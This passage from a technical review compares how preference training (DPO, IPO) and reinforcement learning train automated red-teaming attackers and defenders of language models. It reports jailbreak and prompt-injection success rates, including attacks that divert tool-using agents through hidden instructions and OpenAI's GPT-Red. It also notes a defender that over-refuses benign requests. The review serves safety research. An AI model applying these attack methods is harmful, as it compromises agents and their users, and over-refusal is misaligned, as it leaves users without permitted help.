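| At least one failure in five | Yes | Yes | No pair |
| Number of failures in five | 2 | 1 | A |
| Log probability of the wrong answer | −46.1 | −27.6 | B |
| Log-odds of the wrong answer over the right one | 4.6 | −2.3 | A |
| Share of failures + 0.1 × average log probability | −0.1 | 0.0 | B |

The third and fourth rules both use the target's probabilities but rank A and B differently. The stored wrong answer is a hundred million times more probable after B than after A, but after B the right answer is more probable still. After A, the target is unlikely to write either answer word for word, and the fourth rule considers only their relative probability. This comparison may mean little if a rewritten question has changed so much that neither stored answer fits it.

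Hardy and colleagues trained their attacker with IPO instead of DPO, but their reason for doing so is mistaken. They say that IPO "supports a multi-objective reward function" and DPO does not, because DPO assumes a ranking by a single objective while IPO needs only a correct order within each pair. Their own formula adds the three terms into one number, which is enough to order any two prompts. The DPO loss uses only that order, so the number of objectives in the score makes no difference.

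DPO can serve several aims, including making an attacker's prompts more varied. Li and colleagues scored each prompt by the target's log probability minus a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the attacker were likely to write, and then ran ordinary DPO on this score. Hu and colleagues instead selected pairs for variety by removing near-duplicates from the dataset before DPO.

Having several aims causes trouble when the labels don't come from a single score. Suppose the winner is whichever prompt does better on at least two of effectiveness, fluency and novelty. The labels can then form a cycle, which no set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, but developers have to choose the weights before they label the pairs. In the table's last row, B wins at a weight of 0.1, but A would win at any weight below about 0.067. If developers store the terms separately,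 they can relabel the same prompts with new weights without querying the target again.

There is a better argument for IPO, which Hardy and colleagues also mention: it limits how far the attacker moves from the reference model. For each pair, the IPO loss is

( margin − 1 / (2β) )²

At β = 0.1, the IPO loss is zero when the margin between the winning and losing prompts is 5, and it rises on either side. The DPO loss on the same pair keeps falling as the margin grows. When the score that picks the winners has little randomness, DPO therefore has no finite best margin. IPO constrains only the margin, however, so both prompts can lose probability together.

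### Using the size of the gap

A ranking doesn't show how much better the winning prompt was than the losing one. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, changed the DPO loss to account for the size of that gap. Their target was an agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a messaging service. The attacker tried to divert the agent to a different goal by rewriting instructions hidden in material that the agent would read during its task. Each goal had a reference path, a list of tool calls that would achieve it.

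The score is the share of this path that the agent completes in order, starting from the first call. Unrelated calls in between are allowed. If the path has four calls and the agent makes only the first three, the score is 0.75. With a yes-or-no label, that run would count as a failure, just like a run in which the agent ignored the hidden text.

Zhu and Yang paired rewrites only when they shared the same task, goal and style of attack. They dropped a pair if the two scores differed by less than 0.1. For the rest, they multiplied the loss by the difference:

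loss = −(score of winner − score of loser) · log σ( β · margin )

A pair with scores of 1 and 0 thus counts five times as much as one with scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

The cut-off probably has less effect than it seems to. On a path of K calls, scores move in steps of 1/K. Zhu and Yang print a path of six calls, on which the smallest nonzero difference is 0.17. On any path of ten calls or fewer, the rule removes only exact ties, so most of the effect must come from the weights.

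Weighting pairs by their score gap also makes DPO favour the prompt with the higher average score, rather than the one that wins more comparisons. Suppose that over repeated runs, prompt A beats prompt B by 0.2 two-thirds of the time, and B beats A by 0.8 the other third. Unweighted pairs favour A because it wins more often. Weighted pairs favour B, which has the higher average score, because 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.27 is more than 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.13.

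Zhu and Yang trained three versions of the attacker to see how much this mattered, and tested them on 141 held-out combinations of task and goal. They counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's goal, and averaged the success rates over four kinds of work.

| Pairs used for training | Attack success rate | Average share of path completed |
|---|---|---|
| Success against failure | 37.0% | 41.0% |
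| Progress along the path, unweighted | Below 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Progress along the path, weighted by the gap | 41.8% | 46.6% |

The middle row shows that a finer score doesn't always give better labels. Ranking by progress moved agents further along the path but produced fewer complete successes than yes-or-no labels did. Zhu and Yang suggest that small differences in progress added noise, which fits the improvement from weighting. Alternatively, many unweighted pairs may have taught the attacker to get the agent started on the path, while the evaluation rewarded finishing it. Weighting would help with that too, because a complete success paired with an early failure has a wide gap in progress.

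Weighting doesn't correct for lucky results. Each rewrite's score comes from a run of the agent, so if the agent goes all the way to the end by chance, the resulting pair still gets a large weight.

### Collecting pairs once or throughout training

Zhu and Yang collected their pairs offline. Before any training, the attacker wrote ten rewrites for each combination of task, goal and style. Running the agent on these rewrites produced 16,143 pairs, which stayed fixed during DPO training. Offline collection is simple and takes a predictable amount of compute. It also makes comparisons fairer, because researchers can train rival methods on the same pool of attempts, as Zhu and Yang did.

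The drawback of an offline dataset is that its pairs contain only questions the untrained attacker could already write. If the attacker produces a certain kind of effective question once in a thousand attempts, a batch of ten has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one. Suppose training on related questions raises the rate to one in twenty. A new batch of ten would then have about a 40 per cent chance of containing one, but offline training does not sample new batches.

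In online training, the attacker's current version writes the candidates. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly generated a small batch, ranked it and updated the attacker. They built each batch as a tree. At every turn of the conversation, the attacker wrote two continuations, the target replied to both, and each branch went on separately. Three turns from one opening give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 pairs.

They argue correctly that offline pairs cannot show how the target responds to an improving attacker. But they go too far in saying that an offline dataset requires prior knowledge of prompts that work, and so would defeat the purpose of red teaming. Zhu and Yang's attacker produced its own candidates before training, and scoring partial progress made many of the failed ones useful.

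Many systems fall between the two by collecting pairs in rounds. Diao and colleagues gathered all 125,000 records, trained on the resulting pairs, then repeated the process with the new attacker. Li and colleagues also drew new candidates from the current attacker at each iteration. The dataset is fixed within a round, so the pairs become somewhat out of date before the next collection.

Fresh labels are even more important when the target is also being trained. A prompt that won against an earlier version of the target may fail against the current one, and an old pair would keep training the attacker to write it. Relabelling takes fairly little compute when prompts are ranked by probabilities. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts at each iteration, or 8,192 rewrites, and scored them without generating new responses from the defender.

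### Keeping or resetting the reference model

Training in rounds, unlike training on a single offline dataset, requires a choice about whether to update the reference model between rounds. Diao and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, reset it to the latest attacker each time, so every round starts from that model and departure is measured from it. The alternative is to keep the original attacker as the reference throughout. Wang and colleagues' algorithm has one reference model and no step that updates it.

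The choice changes the meaning of β. If each round reaches the optimum and the rewards stay the same, every reset multiplies a prompt's probability by exp(reward/β) again, before rescaling. After T rounds the result is

p_T(y|x) ∝ p_0(y|x) · exp( T · r(x, y) / β )

where p_0 is the attacker before the first round. This equals a single round with β divided by T. Take the plain and effective questions about the bull, with starting shares of 80 and 20 per cent, rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 1. The effective question's share is 40 per cent after one round, 65 per cent after two and more than 99.9 per cent after ten. With the original reference it would remain at 40 per cent however many rounds there were. A reference that moves therefore puts no fixed limit on the total departure, which makes a loss of variety more likely.

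Resetting the reference at the start of a round also returns every pair's margin to zero, so a pair that the attacker had already learned to order correctly regains a weight of one half in the gradient. With the original reference, a well-ordered pair keeps its large margin and small weight, and training concentrates on pairs that the attacker still orders incorrectly.

With a moving reference, the exponent at the optimum is the sum of the rewards from every round so far, divided by β. If the target changes between rounds, a prompt that worked very well against the first target can therefore stay common long after later targets have learned to resist it. With the original reference, only the latest rewards would count at the optimum, so the attacker could drop an outdated prompt at once, but it would have to relearn any weakness that the newest pairs missed.

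## Does DPO training find harder inputs than other methods?

In the studies that allow a comparison, attackers trained on preference pairs succeeded more often than those trained only by supervised imitation, by between 2 and 96 percentage points. It is much less clear whether DPO does better than reinforcement learning.

### Gains over supervised imitation

Li and colleagues tested their attacker on four sets of goals, once after supervised imitation and again after DPO. The target was always a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters.

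| What the target should do | Goals | Success after imitation | Success after DPO | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 11% |
| Show a sign of a mental disorder | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 21% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 50 | 42% | 98% | 97% |
| Output an exact harmful sentence | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 99% |

The misconceptions are wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, including the one about red capes. The signs of mental disorder come from a psychiatric manual, and the attacker had to make the target talk like someone who showed them.

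Imitation did so well on misconceptions that it left DPO little room to improve. But this explains only part of the difference, because DPO removed just one in nine of the failures that remained after imitation on misconceptions, and nearly all of those that remained on harmful requests.

A more important reason is probably how closely the goals resembled the imitation data. Imitation taught the attacker to work out ordinary prompts from the target's ordinary responses. This is decent preparation for eliciting a misconception, which can come up in a normal conversation about bullfighting, but poor preparation for eliciting responses that the target almost never gives. Li and colleagues say that the harmful sentences were very different from the responses in the imitation data, and that the attacker needed several iterations of DPO to learn to elicit them.

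Those iterations used 5,000 new goals, generated to resemble the test goals. The attacker was therefore trained on relevant new data as well as with a new loss, and the comparison can't separate their effects. A stricter test would continue supervised imitation on successful prompts collected for the same goals. This might have produced much of the gain for harmful requests, where imitation already succeeded 42 per cent of the time. It would have been harder for exact sentences, because at a success rate of 2.6 per cent only about 130 goals would have had a successful prompt to copy, while DPO could form pairs for all 5,000.

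The rewards differed too. For a harmful request, the desired response was a fixed opening in which the target agrees to help. DPO favoured prompts that made this opening more probable, and a judge checked that the response was really harmful. Training therefore rewarded something very close to what the test measured. For a misconception, the two-step method rewarded prompts for eliciting one invented response. A prompt can make that response much more probable without making the target likely to support the belief.

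DPO improved the prompts about misconceptions more than the 2-point rise in success within 25 attempts suggests. The geometric mean of the judge's probability that a response supported the misconception rose from 4.8 to 6.8 per cent, an increase of more than 40 per cent. If every misconception had been equally hard to elicit, and each prompt's chance of success had risen by the same proportion, success within 25 attempts would have risen from 82 to about 92 per cent. It rose only to 83.7 per cent, so DPO seems to have helped mostly with misconceptions that the attacker could already elicit.

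The counting rules may also exaggerate the contrast. A misconception counted as elicited if any of 25 prompts worked. For the harmful requests, Li and colleagues describe sampling 25 prompts and choosing the one that made the desired response most probable, so an attacker could fail even if another of its prompts would have worked. Counting any success might therefore have raised the imitation result of 42 per cent, whereas DPO's result was already 98 per cent and had little room to rise.

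Neither gap is very precise. With 50 goals, each goal is worth 2 points, though luck could not plausibly explain a rise from 21 successes to 49. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the grader for these requests also produces some false positives. The gain on misconceptions is 72 of 3,600 goals. Since TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, many of these goals are different wrong answers to the same question, so the gain could come from fairly few questions.

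Li and colleagues also compare their results with those of GCG, an automated search that changes a prompt token by token and usually produces gibberish. GCG succeeded on 57 per cent of harmful sentences and 56 per cent of harmful requests. But those attacks targeted Llama 2, an older model, and used a different selection of goals, so the figures don't show which method is stronger.

In the ASTPrompter experiments, Hardy and colleagues found a large gain over imitation on a different task. They used IPO, so their results are evidence for training on preference pairs in general, not for the DPO loss. They continued Reddit conversations for three turns and measured the share of the target's outputs that Llama Guard 3 rated more than 50 per cent likely to be unsafe. Perplexity below is the geometric average, measured with the target model.

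| Source of the attacks | Unsafe outputs | Perplexity of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained with IPO | 39.0% | 39 |
| Attacker trained by imitation | 7.4% | 34 |
| AdvPrompter, a rival trained attacker | 5.7% | 83 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 72 |
| Untrained model | 2.6% | 21 |

The IPO attacker succeeded about five times as often as the imitation attacker, and its text was only slightly less natural. Hardy and colleagues conclude that their method beat every baseline on both likelihood and success, but in their own results the imitation attacker and the untrained model both wrote text with lower perplexity, which contradicts the claim about likelihood.

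The comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the training method either, because the imitation attacker learned from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings, while the IPO attacker practised on Reddit conversations with the target. Llama Guard 3 supplied both the training score and the test result, which favours an attacker that has learned what this classifier flags. All the figures come from one random seed.

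Tests on other targets suggest that the choice of attacker model mattered more than the choice of target. An attacker built from Mistral 7B drew average unsafe scores between 0.66 and 0.76 from all four targets, while one built from the much smaller TinyLlama drew scores between 0.06 and 0.07. None of these targets had chat training, which may be why their differences mattered so little.

### Repeated rounds against a changing target

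Diao and colleagues kept every version of their attacker and target and tested all sixteen attacker-target combinations. The first attacker was trained only by imitation. Each later attacker had one more round of DPO, using preference pairs from attacks on the latest target at the time. For each combination, they measured the attack success rate by sampling five prompts per seed and five responses per prompt.

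| Attacker | Original target | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 54.89% | 16.44% | 6.33% | 3.12% |
| After 1 round of DPO | 88.21% | 59.02% | 14.55% | 7.08% |
| After 2 rounds | 91.28% | 90.55% | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| After 3 rounds | 95.17% | 97.06% | 92.93% | 73.97% |

Against a fixed target, the attacker's success rate rose from 54.89 to 95.17 per cent over three rounds (first column), and 33 of those 40 percentage points came in the first round. The original attacker's success rate fell to 3.12 per cent as the target improved (first row).

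The first round of DPO used pairs from the original target, the second from the once-updated target, and the third from the twice-updated one. Each attacker succeeded 88 to 93 per cent of the time against the target that supplied its latest pairs, but 51 to 74 per cent of the time against the next version. Each round thus produced an attacker suited to the target it had trained against, though some of its skill carried over to the next one. The third attacker gained against the newer targets and still did well against the older ones.

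Training used Llama Guard 2 to choose the winning prompts, and Diao and colleagues name no separate classifier for measuring success in this table. If Llama Guard 2 also measured success, some of the rise may come from the generator learning what the classifier wrongly flags. The target's falling rates may be affected in the same way, because its training also rewarded responses that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe.

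Success also rose against public models not used in training, from 6.02 to 56.68 per cent against Llama 3 70B and from 16 to 66 per cent against GPT-4. This is good evidence that the prompts didn't just exploit quirks of one target. It doesn't rule out quirks of the classifier, which could make the same mistakes on responses from any model. Ratings of a sample of responses by humans or an unrelated judge would be a better check.

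On the same public models, the DPO attacker did far better than several established attacks, including GCG, which succeeded against GPT-4 only 2.42 per cent of the time. But Diao and colleagues generated the GCG prompts against a different model, Vicuna 7B, and reused them. GCG normally tailors its search to the model it attacks, so this comparison measures how well its prompts transfer, not how strong the method is.

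The results also depended heavily on the starting model. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B as both attacker and target, success against the original target rose only from 32.89 to 57.00 per cent. Against the final target, none of the four attackers reached 1.3 per cent. They call this consistent with the first experiment, but it differs in that the Qwen target improved so fast that the attacker never caught up. One possible cause is a shortage of training pairs once almost every prompt failed.

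The tables don't include an attacker trained with three more rounds of imitation instead of DPO. Diao and colleagues did compare the two losses on the same data when training targets. One round of DPO cut the target's failure rate on their test set from 62.20 to 21.35 per cent, while after one round of imitation the rate was 67.90 per cent. Losing examples can therefore matter a lot for targets, but they may help attackers less. A target has to stop giving certain responses, which imitation doesn't directly teach, whereas an attacker mainly has to produce prompts that work.

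### Training an attacker and a defender together

AdvGame updates both models at every step instead of in separate rounds. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, gave it two kinds of seed: harmful requests and benign ones. Let x be the seed, y the prompt that the attacker writes from it, and z the defender's response. The two models maximise

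attacker: average of r_att(x, y, z) − β · KL(attacker ‖ its reference model)

defender: average of r_def(x, y, z) − β · KL(defender ‖ its reference model)

On a harmful seed, the defender should deflect by offering safe, related information instead of what the request asks for, while the attacker tries to get it to comply. On a benign seed, the aims are reversed. If the seed asks how to kill a Linux process, the defender should explain how, and the attacker tries to reword the question so that the defender avoids answering. Including benign seeds penalises a defender that refuses everything.

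Paulus and colleagues make the game non-zero-sum by rewarding the attacker only when the defender treats a harmful request as benign or a benign one as harmful. If the attacker's reward were simply the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection.

Neither reward exists as a number in the main version. A judge compares two outputs, and DPO learns from its choices. Each training step works as follows:

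1. The attacker writes two prompts for every seed in a batch.
2. The judge checks whether each prompt keeps the meaning of its seed.
3. The defender responds twice to each prompt that passes, and the judge picks the better response. This gives the defender one preference pair per prompt.
4. The judge compares the two prompts by looking at the better response to each, which gives the attacker one pair. If only one prompt kept the seed's meaning, it wins automatically, and if neither did, the attacker learns nothing from that seed.
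5. Both models take a DPO training step on their own pairs.

Because step 4 uses the better response, the attacker practises against a slightly stronger defender than the current one.

The models that write the prompts and responses are not quite the models in training. They are running averages of them, updated after each step by

new average = (1 − γ) · old average + γ · current model

where the formula applies to every parameter in the network. Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and call it a decay rate. Taken literally, the formula would then replace 95 per cent of the average at every step, which is hardly averaging at all. They probably follow the usual convention, in which the average keeps 95 per cent of its old value and takes about 14 steps to absorb half of a change. The averaged models therefore lag a little behind the trained ones and change more smoothly.

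In theory, the defender's best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker writes that prompt. The attacker matters in practice because a real network can't learn the best response to every possible prompt, and the attacker determines which prompts the defender is trained on.

Paulus and colleagues tested the parts of this design on Qwen2.5-7B. The figures below are attack success rates on three fixed collections of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o judging whether each response was harmful. Lower rates mean a more resistant defender. A pairwise judge compares two outputs, while a scalar judge scores each output separately.

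| Training | Judge | Samples from | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Averaged models | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, attacker fixed | Pairwise | Averaged models | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO | Scalar | Averaged models | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO | Pairwise | Current models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | Scalar | Current models | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
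| GRPO | Scalar | Averaged models | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% |

The fixed attacker learned to write prompts in the right format but not to make them more effective. Using it instead of a trained attacker raised the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent but hardly changed the rate on HarmBench. Training the attacker was therefore worthwhile, but the defender made more than 80 per cent of its improvement on each collection with the fixed attacker, so most of the benefit came from practising on reworded requests of any quality.

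Removing the averaging had a much larger effect, raising the failure rate to 19.9 per cent on HarmBench and 49.5 per cent on WildJailbreak, much worse than with a fixed attacker. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model training on its own latest outputs overfits to recent changes. This seems plausible when two models are trained against each other, because an unusual update to one immediately changes the training data of both.

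These tests measure the defender, so they are only indirect evidence of how hard the attacker's prompts were. Paulus and colleagues also tested the attacker directly. It wrote ten prompts for each HarmBench goal, and they counted a success if any of the ten worked. They compared it with GCG, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR and TAP, a language model revises its prompts after seeing the target's responses.

| Target before safety training in the game | DPO attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
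|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |

The DPO attacker came second on Qwen and last on Llama. This is still respectable, because it wrote its ten prompts without seeing any responses, while the other methods searched separately for each goal. But the table has no result for the attacker before training, and ten attempts alone can produce a fairly high success rate, so we don't know how much DPO contributed.

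### Does DPO do better than GRPO?

In the Qwen experiments, the full DPO version beat GRPO on all three collections. On HarmBench the defender failed 4.7 per cent of the time after DPO and 14.9 per cent after GRPO. Paulus and colleagues gave every run the same limits of 48 hours and 1,000 steps, but the two versions differed in more than the training method.

One difference between the methods was that GRPO used scalar scores from its judge and DPO used pairwise choices. When DPO's preference pairs also came from scalar scores, neither method had a consistent advantage. DPO's HarmBench result worsened to 14.1 per cent, almost the same as GRPO's. GRPO did better on WildJailbreak (22.3 per cent against 30.8), and DPO did better on DAN (20.7 per cent against 31.7).

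GRPO can also use a pairwise judge if the program turns the judge's verdicts into scores. Paulus and colleagues found that this made the defender safer but noticeably less useful, so they kept the scalar version for their main comparison. The result also suggests that the judge accounts for a good part of the gap. A later section covers why scalar judges do worse.

The other difference was the source of the samples. GRPO's main version trained on samples from the current models and DPO's on samples from the averaged models, and each method worked better that way. Sampling from the averaged models cut DPO's failure rate on HarmBench from 19.9 to 4.7 per cent but raised GRPO's from 14.9 to 33.6 per cent, slightly above the rate with no training. When both methods used samples from the current models, GRPO did better on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though DPO still had the pairwise judge.

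DPO's advantage on Qwen therefore came from the combination of the loss, the judge and the averaging. The loss mattered because it allowed DPO to benefit from averaging, which GRPO could not do.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the ranking reversed. The defender trained with GRPO failed on 1.7 per cent of HarmBench prompts, against 7.4 per cent for DPO, and on 0.3 per cent of DAN prompts, against 42.0 per cent. Much of GRPO's lower failure rate came from excessive caution. The GRPO defender complied with only 45.6 per cent of benign but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 69.9 per cent for the DPO defender and 98.8 per cent for the original model. It also scored 20.7 on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness, while the DPO defender scored 41.0. Developers who want a usable chatbot would probably prefer the DPO version, although GRPO does better if attack success is the only measure.

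Some of AdvGame's gains do not come from DPO. Its GRPO version resembles the earlier Self-RedTeam, in which one network plays both attacker and defender in a zero-sum game. On Qwen, the GRPO version of AdvGame had a WildJailbreak failure rate of 22.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam. Both methods use reinforcement learning, so the difference probably comes from AdvGame's separate networks and different rewards.

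All these comparisons between GRPO and DPO concern the defender. Paulus and colleagues tested the DPO-trained attacker against defenders trained with both methods, but they report no results for a GRPO-trained attacker. Their experiments therefore can't show which method produces harder prompts. They also acknowledge that better settings or rewards might improve GRPO.

### What OpenAI's choice of reinforcement learning shows

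GPT-Red is a much larger system built on a similar idea. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5.5 to attack a varied group of defenders that were also being trained. Its main task is prompt injection, planting instructions in material such as an email or a web page so that an AI agent follows them instead of its user's.

In each episode, the attacker receives a scenario and a goal, and can try out attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing material a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning then updates both. The training used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

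The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did in scenarios from a 2025 competition. Comparing it with GPT-5.5 is a better test of the training, because both models could try out their attacks before submitting them. GPT-Red succeeded in more of the competition scenarios. In a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on harder ones. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach an attacker to find harder inputs than a strong model can find through repeated attempts.

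In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues also found that defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was still learning than against a frozen one. AdvGame's fixed-attacker test gave a similar result. When only the attacker trained, it became good at beating the defender it practised on but worse at beating others. Training against a varied group of defenders reduces this problem and keeps the attacks more varied.

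Wallace and colleagues report no comparison with DPO, so none of this shows that DPO would have done worse. GPT-Red also had a far stronger starting model, more computation and a wider range of scenarios than any DPO attacker described here. Its success shows that reinforcement learning works at this scale, but DPO remains untested there.

Reinforcement learning suits GPT-Red for some practical reasons. In many of the scenarios, a program can check whether the attack worked, for instance by looking for a secret code in the defender's output. This reduces the need for a pairwise judge, which is most useful when outputs are hard to score individually. GPT-Red's episodes are also long, with many attempts before the final attack. DPO could compare two whole episodes, but a single label would give little information about which steps made one better. GRPO has a similar problem when it scores only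 the final result, though it can use the results of a whole group of episodes at once.

### When reusing samples saves money

Labelling an attacker's prompt usually requires at least one response from the target and a verdict from a judge. If the target is an agent that spends several minutes on a task, or a commercial model that charges for each query, labelling can take more time or money than training the attacker. DPO can reduce both because its loss doesn't require pairs from the current model.

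Suppose a developer wants to try four values of β. With offline DPO, all four attackers can train on pairs from the same 125,000 responses, which one round of Diao and colleagues' method collects. With GRPO, each attacker normally generates its own prompts throughout training, so four runs of the same size would need 500,000 responses. The difference grows with the number of settings, starting models or loss variants being compared.

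AdvGame offers some support for this, since DPO worked well on samples from a slightly older model and GRPO did not. But Paulus and colleagues generated and judged new samples at every step, and the averaged models were probably only a few dozen steps behind. Their results don't show that DPO can keep learning from samples that are thousands of steps old.

Reinforcement learning can also reuse some material. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on stored attacks from GPT-Red, which saved the work of finding new ones. GPT-5.6 still had to generate a fresh response to each attack, and the system had to score it. These steps are hard to avoid because GPT-5.6 is the defender, and its responses are what the training is meant to improve.

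DPO therefore saves the most when the target stays the same, each query is expensive, and the developer wants to train several attackers. It saves much less in a system like GPT-Red, where the defenders keep changing.

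## Why can the probability of the winning prompt fall?

DPO training can make an attacker less likely to write the prompts labelled as winners in its training data, while other outputs become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen even when every label is correct, because the loss depends on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, not on how likely either prompt is.

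### Two outcomes with the same loss

Suppose that before training the attacker writes the winning question about the bull 20 per cent of the time, the losing one 30 per cent, and some other question the remaining 50 per cent. Here are two ways in which training might change this, with β = 0.1:

| | Winner | Loser | Other question | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
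| Winner falls | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 1.61 | 0.616 |
| Winner rises | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1.61 | 0.616 |

In the middle row, the winner's probability has halved, so its log-ratio is log 0.5 = −0.69. The loser's has fallen to a tenth, so its log-ratio is log 0.1 = −2.30. The margin is the difference, 1.61, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616. The bottom row has the same margin and therefore the same loss, although the attacker writes the winner four times as often as in the middle row.

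In the middle row, all the probability the pair loses goes to the other question. If that question works better than the winner, the attacker has improved. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the outputs that gain probability are as good as the winner, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For a real attacker, "other" means every prompt it could write outside the pair, and almost none of these appear in any pair.

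*C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025), since renamed *C2-DPO*, describes the loss as underspecified because it places one condition on two unknown probabilities. In the paper's example, the label gives the winner a 10 in 11 chance of being better, rather than certainty, so the loss has a minimum. With β = 1 and starting probabilities of 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser, the minimum requires only that the winner become 20 times as probable as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, so the loss can reach its minimum even as both probabilities fall almost to zero. (The paper prints 0.0002 instead of 0.00005, which would give a ratio of 5.)

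This account explains why the loss permits displacement but not why displacement happens, since the loss also permits the winning prompt's probability to rise. It also assumes these softer labels, or training that stops early, because with ordinary labels the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

### Similar winners and losers

To find out why the winner's probability falls, Razin and colleagues tested a model on answers one token long. They gave it a statement and asked whether it agreed. After briefly training it by imitation, they trained it with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers. The table shows the largest drop in the winner's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

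| Model | Winner over loser | Winner's probability | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved the probability to "yes" in lower case, which hardly matters. But when OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", much of the probability went to "Yes". Displacement occurred in these tests with only one prompt and one-token outputs, although earlier researchers had blamed it on long outputs, large datasets or limited model capacity. It also occurred without the initial imitation training, and with IPO in place of DPO.

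At each position, the network produces a list of numbers, its hidden representation of the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the hidden representation towards the winning token's list minus the losing token's. This also raises the score of any other token whose list points in that direction. That score can rise by more than the winner's, which can lower the winner's probability.

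An invented example with two numbers per token shows how. Let the first number say how positive the word is, and the second how ordinary it is as an answer to a yes-or-no question:

- No = (−1, 2)
- Never = (−2, 0)
- Yes = (1, 2)

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (1, 2). Moving the hidden representation by that amount changes the score of "No" by 3, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by 5. If the model started with 85 per cent on "No", 14 on "Yes" and 1 on "Never", "No" falls to 45 per cent and "Yes" rises to 55. The margin is 5, so training has gone well by DPO's measure. Subtracting "Never" cancelled the negative meaning that the two words share. What remained was mainly that "No" is an ordinary answer, and "Yes" is an even more ordinary one here.

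For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden representations at every position in the winner to get a list H_w, and do the same for the loser to get H_l. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The derivation treats each hidden representation as if training could change it freely, which is a considerable simplification. The score predicted displacement well all the same. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the group's score, the further its winners fell, and in the groups with low scores the winners rose. The number of edits needed to turn one output into the other did not predict displacement.

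They then used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and refusals were preferred to responses that complied. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. As with "No" and "Never", training a model to prefer one refusal to another does little to reinforce refusing itself.

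### The squeezing effect

Lowering the losing prompt's probability can also directly lower the winning prompt's. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, show that when training lowers one token's probability, softmax moves probability mainly to the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It happens because the training step lowers the penalised token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest rise.

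In this example, one such step acts on the loser and nothing pushes the winner up:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 80% | 89.3% |
| Winner | 10% | 5.5% |
| Another token | 9% | 4.9% |
| Loser | 1% | 0.2% |

The loser's probability could fall by only one percentage point, so nearly all of the favourite's gain came from the winner and the remaining token. If the loser had started at 41 per cent and the favourite at 40, the same step would have raised the winner's probability slightly, to 10.7 per cent. Squeezing is most harmful when training lowers the probability of text the model already hardly ever writes.

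DPO also pushes the winner up. If every token's score could move independently, this push and the downward push on the loser would cancel for all other tokens, and the winner could only rise. In a real network, they cancel only partly. After the first word where the two outputs differ, their later words follow different openings. The network uses the same parameters for both, so lowering the scores of the loser's words also changes the winner's scores. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated in this setting.

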